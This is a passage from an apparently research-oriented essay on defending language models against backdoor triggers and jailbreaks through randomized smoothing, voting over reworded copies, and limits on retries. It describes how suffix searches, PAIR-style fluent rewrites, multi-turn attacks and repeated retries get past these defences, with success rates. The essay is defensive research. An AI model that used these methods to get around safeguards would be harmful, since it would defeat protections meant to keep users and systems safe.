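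Randomly rewording the model's own answers might work well here. Training taught these models to refuse when the earlier answer was nearly identical but lacked "dormant", so "inactive" would probably not trigger them. If a program reworded the earlier answer separately for each run, choosing evenly among five wordings that included the trigger, a majority vote of three runs would fail about 10% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 1.2%. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and an attacker who had also trained the model on the synonyms would defeat it.

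### Voting over randomly edited copies

He, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined random changes with a vote in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*. Their method protects classifiers, which assign a label to a text, when developers build them from a downloaded model that may contain a backdoor.

During training, the method adds random noise to the parameters of the classifier's ten layers nearest the output. After training, it makes 20 copies of the classifier, each with different noise. When a text arrives, a search program alters one part after another and measures how much the model's output changes. This resembles fuzzing, in which testers feed a program mutated inputs to expose bugs. Parts with a large effect are the most likely to contain a trigger, so the method concentrates its random edits there, inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping words. Each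 copy reads its own edited version of the text, and the copies vote on the label.

The method comes with a certificate, a guarantee that the label stays correct if the attacker has changed no more than a certain share of the text. According to He and colleagues, that share averages 29% to 37% of the tokens, depending on the task, or about six or seven words in a 20-word sentence.

The guarantee has demanding conditions. If all 20 copies agree, there is 95% confidence that the label would win at least 86% of the vote in the long run. For the guarantee to hold, the theorem then requires a chance below 36% that any part of the trigger escapes the random edits. For a three-word trigger, each word must be altered at least 86% of the time, which is practical only if the search has found the right place. The proof also assumes that, on texts without a trigger, the noisy copies give the same label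 as a model that nobody attacked. According to He and colleagues, a small enough learning rate approximately ensures this, but they don't prove it.

In tests on BERT, attacks still succeeded 19% to 45% of the time. These rates were lower than with earlier defences in nearly every comparison, but much higher than a guarantee covering a third of the text might suggest. BadPre, the attack behind the "cf" trigger in the Verilog study, succeeded 19% to 39% of the time, even though a few rare tokens would normally fall well within the certified share. Either many texts had a much smaller certified share than the average, or the assumption failed for them. With Llama 3, a larger model, the strongest of the three attacks succeeded 24% to 27% of the time.

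The certificate does not cover open-ended replies, because the answer for each copy must come from a fixed list of labels. It also does not cover triggers that rewrite most of a sentence, such as a change of style. Like other forms of smoothing, the method offers no protection if an attacker has corrupted the model's answers to all the nearby texts.

### What a single rewording leaves out

The other tests reword or trim each input once and accept the result, whereas Christiano would repeat the work and vote. We can't tell from their success rates how much voting would help, because the rates are averages over many inputs. After paraphrasing, "cf" still worked 12% of the time on VerilogEval. If GPT-5 has a 12% chance of keeping the token each time it rewords any request, a vote among three paraphrases would reduce the failures to about 4%. But if it always keeps the token in the same 12% of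 requests, voting changes nothing. To find out which is true, researchers would need to paraphrase each request many times and record how often it fails. A vote of three would hardly help against "security" in either case, because that trigger still worked 49% of the time.

These tests are easier on the defender than Christiano's scheme in one respect, because GPT-5 could safely read triggers planted in a different model. In meta-execution, copies of the vulnerable agent do the rewording, so a copy that reads the trigger may fail before it can rephrase anything. A defender could avoid this by having an unrelated model do the rewording, although that model might copy the trigger, as happened with the emoji.

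In the tests, however, the model that answers still reads the whole text, including anything the rewriter kept. Meta-execution would show each copy of the model only a small piece, which might stop some of the triggers that survive rewording. A copy that is shown two words at a time can't recognise a sentence template, and could hardly recognise a biblical style. A one-word trigger such as "security" would still reach the model. Choosing randomly between "security", "secure" and "safe" doesn't protect the model if it reacts to all three, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which synonyms are harmless.

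## Does the defence hold when the attacker adapts and tries again?

An attacker who plants a trigger has to choose it before training ends, but one who searches a trained model for triggers can study the defence first and keep trying until one gets past it. On language models, most of these searches are for jailbreaks. In one well-known method, a program adds a short, gibberish-looking suffix to a harmful request and adjusts the suffix until the model stops refusing.

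Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that small random changes can stop these suffixes from working. Unaltered suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2, two early open models. After random changes to 10% of the characters in each suffix, the success rate could fall below 1%. A likely reason is that the search tests only exact strings, so it doesn't favour ones that would still work with a typo. Changing a single character can also change how the tokenizer divides the text around it.

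SmoothLLM uses this brittleness as a defence:

1. Make several copies of the message and change a small share of the characters in each at random.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer complies with a harmful request, and take the majority.
4. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority.

The program alters the whole message because it has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it might be. When it used more than six copies and replaced characters at random, the suffixes worked less than 1% of the time on both models.

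SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters are changed. The average attack on Llama 2 was 168 characters long, including a 95-character suffix. If SmoothLLM changes 16 characters in each copy and k is 8, the suffix still works in about a fifth of the copies, and a vote among ten copies gives the wrong result roughly 1% of the time.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. The success rate falls steadily as more characters change, but it doesn't reach zero. For one set of attacks on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

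success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives 4.4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. That last figure is an average over many suffixes, so, as with the rewording tests, it doesn't show how much voting would help.

### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Changing characters is much less effective against an attack that works through its meaning. Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM against PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites a request in plausible English until the target complies. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though the reduction was far larger on GPT-3.5.

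*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the random typos with rewording. Its program has the model reword a message in several ways, such as summarising it, translating it or putting its verbs in the past tense, and then takes a vote. In the best version of the program, a small trained network chooses which kinds of rewording to use for each message.

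They also found that rewording can preserve what makes a gibberish suffix work. Some of the gibberish evidently had a meaning for the model, since many suffixes became readable instructions about the tone or format of the answer when Vicuna paraphrased them. People shown one of the model's answers and two paraphrased requests picked the request behind the answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

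Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested both defences on six recent open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They used fluent jailbreaks, most of them already public, and did not adapt them to the defences. On average, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. A few typos don't change a role-play scenario, so most copies get the same answer as the original would have, and the vote changes little.

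Four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks without any defence, so these averages depend mainly on the other two. SmoothLLM raised the success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% and lowered it on Granite 4.1 from 56% to 49%. The drop on Granite could easily be chance. The rise on Phi-4 is harder to explain by chance alone, but it was the largest increase in 30 comparisons, so chance may still have contributed.

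An earlier comparison of guardrails, *SoK* (2025), ranked SmoothLLM last on average attack success. On Llama-3-8B, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 13% to 2%, but the average over nine kinds of attack rose from 23.7% to 30.3%. The rise came from a single attack that spreads a request over several turns, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. The average over the other eight fell slightly, from 23.8% to 23.0%. This suggests that SmoothLLM has little effect on most attacks, rather than being generally harmful.

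### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM this way. Because it changes characters at random, the standard search for attack suffixes can't run on it directly, so they searched against a simplified stand-in and used the resulting suffixes on the real system. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this finding. This is weak evidence of security, since it shows only that one way of adapting one kind of attack did not help.

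Fluent attacks can adapt more easily, because the only feedback the rewriting model needs is whether the defended system complied. Ji and colleagues ran two such attacks directly against their best defence on Vicuna, and the attacks succeeded on 34% and 42% of 50 harmful requests. The same attacks succeeded 48% and 56% of the time against the strongest version of SmoothLLM, and 76% and 90% of the time with no defence.

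Lin, Niu and colleagues repeated the comparison with PAIR on four models in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). The attacker developed the "prepared" attacks in the table against the undefended model.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM, prepared | SmoothLLM, adaptive | Semantic smoothing, prepared | Semantic smoothing, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 52% | 60% | 22% | 28% |
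| Llama 2 | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 24% | 28% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 34% | 40% | 24% | 22% |

Adapting the attack made only a small difference, but SmoothLLM offered little protection even against the original attack. On Qwen2.5, the adaptive attack succeeded nearly as often as an attack on the undefended model. SmoothLLM also roughly halved the three open models' scores on an instruction-following test.

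Lin and colleagues' own method adds random typos and then has a model rewrite the result. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded 2% to 22% of the time, and the models followed instructions almost as well as they did without it. The guarantee in the title applies only when the model refuses a single altered copy well over half the time. The method keeps its answers useful partly by giving the model the original question once the vote across the altered copies favours answering. That would be a mistake with a trigger such as "not playing solitaire", because the model would find nothing to refuse in the altered copies and would then receive the phrase intact.

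These adaptive attacks may be much weaker than a determined attacker's. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put far more effort into attacking 12 other defences, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They broke most of the defences with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations of the majority had found rates near zero. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

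The 12 defences didn't include SmoothLLM or semantic smoothing, so the results don't show how either would have done. But one of the 12 relied on a secret, as random wording does. It ran the model a second time with a hidden substitute task and raised an alarm if the model took the same actions. Search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Fresh random choices are a better secret than a hidden task, because reading about the method doesn't reveal them. An attacker can still look for a message that works whatever the choices are.

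### One success in many tries

Even if no message works reliably, an attacker may be able to send one many times. If each try succeeds with chance d, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − d)ᴺ

In the solitaire example, a copy writes the trigger with probability 1/60, and a vote among three copies at a single step fails 0.082% of the time. If each try gives the attacker one such step, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. With five copies, the vote fails 0.0045% of the time, and the attacker's chance over 1,000 tries falls to about 4.4%.

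A longer task gives the attacker more chances per run. If each run has 100 such steps and three copies vote at each, the attacker's chance of success in a single run, d, is 7.9%, and the chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs is 56%.

Real models have small chances of failure that an attacker can exploit by retrying. Jones and colleagues found many harmful requests that a model answered, but in fewer than 1% of attempts. Someone who tests each request once will usually see a refusal and may conclude that the request is safe.

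### The Nag Factor

Randomness means an attacker can succeed by repeating the same input, whereas a deterministic system would give the same answer every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

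Suppose a randomised image classifier is right 99% of the time on each of 1,000 images. If its owner fixes the random choices once, it will be right every time on about 990 images and wrong every time on the other ten. Both versions are equally accurate on a single try. But if someone submits every image 100 times, the randomised version will make at least one mistake on about 634 of them, while the fixed version will fail on the same ten.

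Lucas and colleagues measured this effect on randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They grouped the results into votes of different sizes, up to the 100 copies recommended in the original work on smoothing. For comparison, they fixed the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so that every image received the same noise patterns each time. At every vote size, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one as the attacker made more attempts, even when each attempt only resubmitted the same image.

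Randomness might still be useful if it made carefully designed attacks harder. To test this, Lucas and colleagues attacked random and fixed versions of three defences with a standard method that makes small, deliberate changes to an image. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each took a vote over about five noisy copies of the image. The benefit came from averaging the model's answers over several nearby images, which worked just as well with fixed noise. A second defence, which adds noise and then adjusts the image to look more like the training data, performed almost the same in both versions.

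The third defence adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Under attack, the defended classifier labelled 67% of images correctly with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns, and 88% with fully random noise. Rotating three patterns worked as well as full randomness. Most of the protection therefore came from cleaning up the image, but some variety in the noise helped. Rotating patterns also makes the defence somewhat vulnerable to retries again, since the same image can get a different answer the next time.

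Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible. They also argue that it makes defences harder to evaluate, because noise can disrupt an attack algorithm without removing the underlying weakness. If designers use randomness, they should also test a deterministic version of the defence.

This advice does not apply directly to Christiano's defence. Smoothing averages over many altered images, even with fixed noise. Random wording works only while the attacker can't predict the choices, so fixed choices would have to stay secret.

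The mathematical guarantee of randomised smoothing also depends on keeping the fixed seed secret, as Lucas and colleagues note. In their experiments, though, an attacker who knew the seed gained almost no advantage when at least five copies voted. They left the reason as an open question.

### Making retries less useful

A defender can calculate the seed from the message and a secret key, with a function such as SipHash. The same message then always leads to the same choices, while different messages lead to unrelated ones. If d is 0.082%, an attacker who sends one message 1,000 times still has a 0.082% chance of succeeding, instead of 56%.

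The attacker can get a new seed by changing a comma, so sending 1,000 slightly different messages again gives a 56% chance of success. The program could ignore punctuation and capital letters when it calculates the seed, but ten words with one synonym each still give 1,024 versions of a message. Using the same seed for every message has much the same problem, because a small change in the text can change which random number decides each word. An agent that reads web pages or emails will also rarely receive exactly the same input twice.

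Tying the seed to the input also makes a successful attack repeatable. A message that works once by luck will then work every time, whereas with fresh randomness it would probably fail the next time. The attacker can therefore post it on a forum for others to use. The defender has to decide whether many people repeating one attack is worse than one person succeeding at all.

Limiting the number of attempts also works against varied messages. If each try has a 0.082% chance of success, an attacker limited to ten tries succeeds only 0.8% of the time. But an attacker with 100 accounts is back to 1,000 tries. A failed attempt may also look like an ordinary question about card games, so the defender can't easily tell whose messages to count. Limits are easier to enforce on an action that users rarely need, such as changing a password, than on conversation.

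Raising the number of votes helps most, as long as copies fail independently. The table continues the solitaire example, with one step per try and a new random choice each time.

| Copies that vote | Chance that one try works | Chance of a success in 1,000 tries | Chance of a success in a million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,200 | 56% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 22,000 | 4.4% | almost 100% |
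| 7 | 1 in 390,000 | 0.26% | 93% |
| 9 | 1 in 6.5 million | 0.015% | 14% |
| 11 | 1 in 110 million | 0.0009% | 0.9% |

Every two extra copies make a success roughly 17 times rarer, so the attacker's work grows much faster than the defender's. Robey and colleagues make a similar argument for SmoothLLM, which typically uses at most 20 queries per message, while the standard search uses about 256,000 to find one suffix. But an attacker can reuse a suffix, whereas the defender has to run the extra queries on every message, including harmless ones.

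The table no longer applies if some messages make all the copies fail together. If one variant in 100,000 does this, an attacker who tries a million variants will almost certainly find one, no matter how many copies vote.

The acceptable risk depends on whether the harm can be undone. If an agent insults one user in 1,200, its owner can apologise and fix the problem. If it reveals a password or runs an attacker's program, as Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did, the attacker needs to succeed only once, so the defender has to keep the total chance of a success over all expected attempts low. To hold that chance to 1% over a million tries, d must be no more than about one in 100 million. The defender can save computation by using fewer than eleven copies for steps that couldn't do permanent damage, as long as a failure in an earlier step can't bypass the final vote.

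### Forecasting rare failures

To choose the number of votes, a defender needs to know how dangerous the worst messages will be, but can test only a small share of them. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method is meant for this problem. When the messages differ, each has its own chance of success, p₁, p₂ and so on, and the retry formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If an attacker sends a thousand different messages, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. In the experiments, this combined chance was sometimes high even though no single message was likely to cause a failure.

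Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

The method estimates c and b from the ten riskiest test queries and then extends the curve. Suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 100,000. The curve then predicts that one query in a million fails more than 0.13% of the time, a rate far higher than any a defender would have seen after testing only 1,000 queries.

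For the riskiest query, this method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test results. A forecast that is too low leads the defender to use too few votes. The forecasts still depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be riskiest in the sample.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops a way to estimate each query's risk with less compute, and uses the results to predict how likely it is that at least one of n new queries will exceed a chosen risk limit. Its test set contains 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, so it includes the kind of small variation an attacker would use to get around a fixed seed.

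Both methods assume that future queries resemble the test queries. They can help a defender prepare for an attacker who picks the best of a million such queries, but not for one who writes a message unlike any in the test set.
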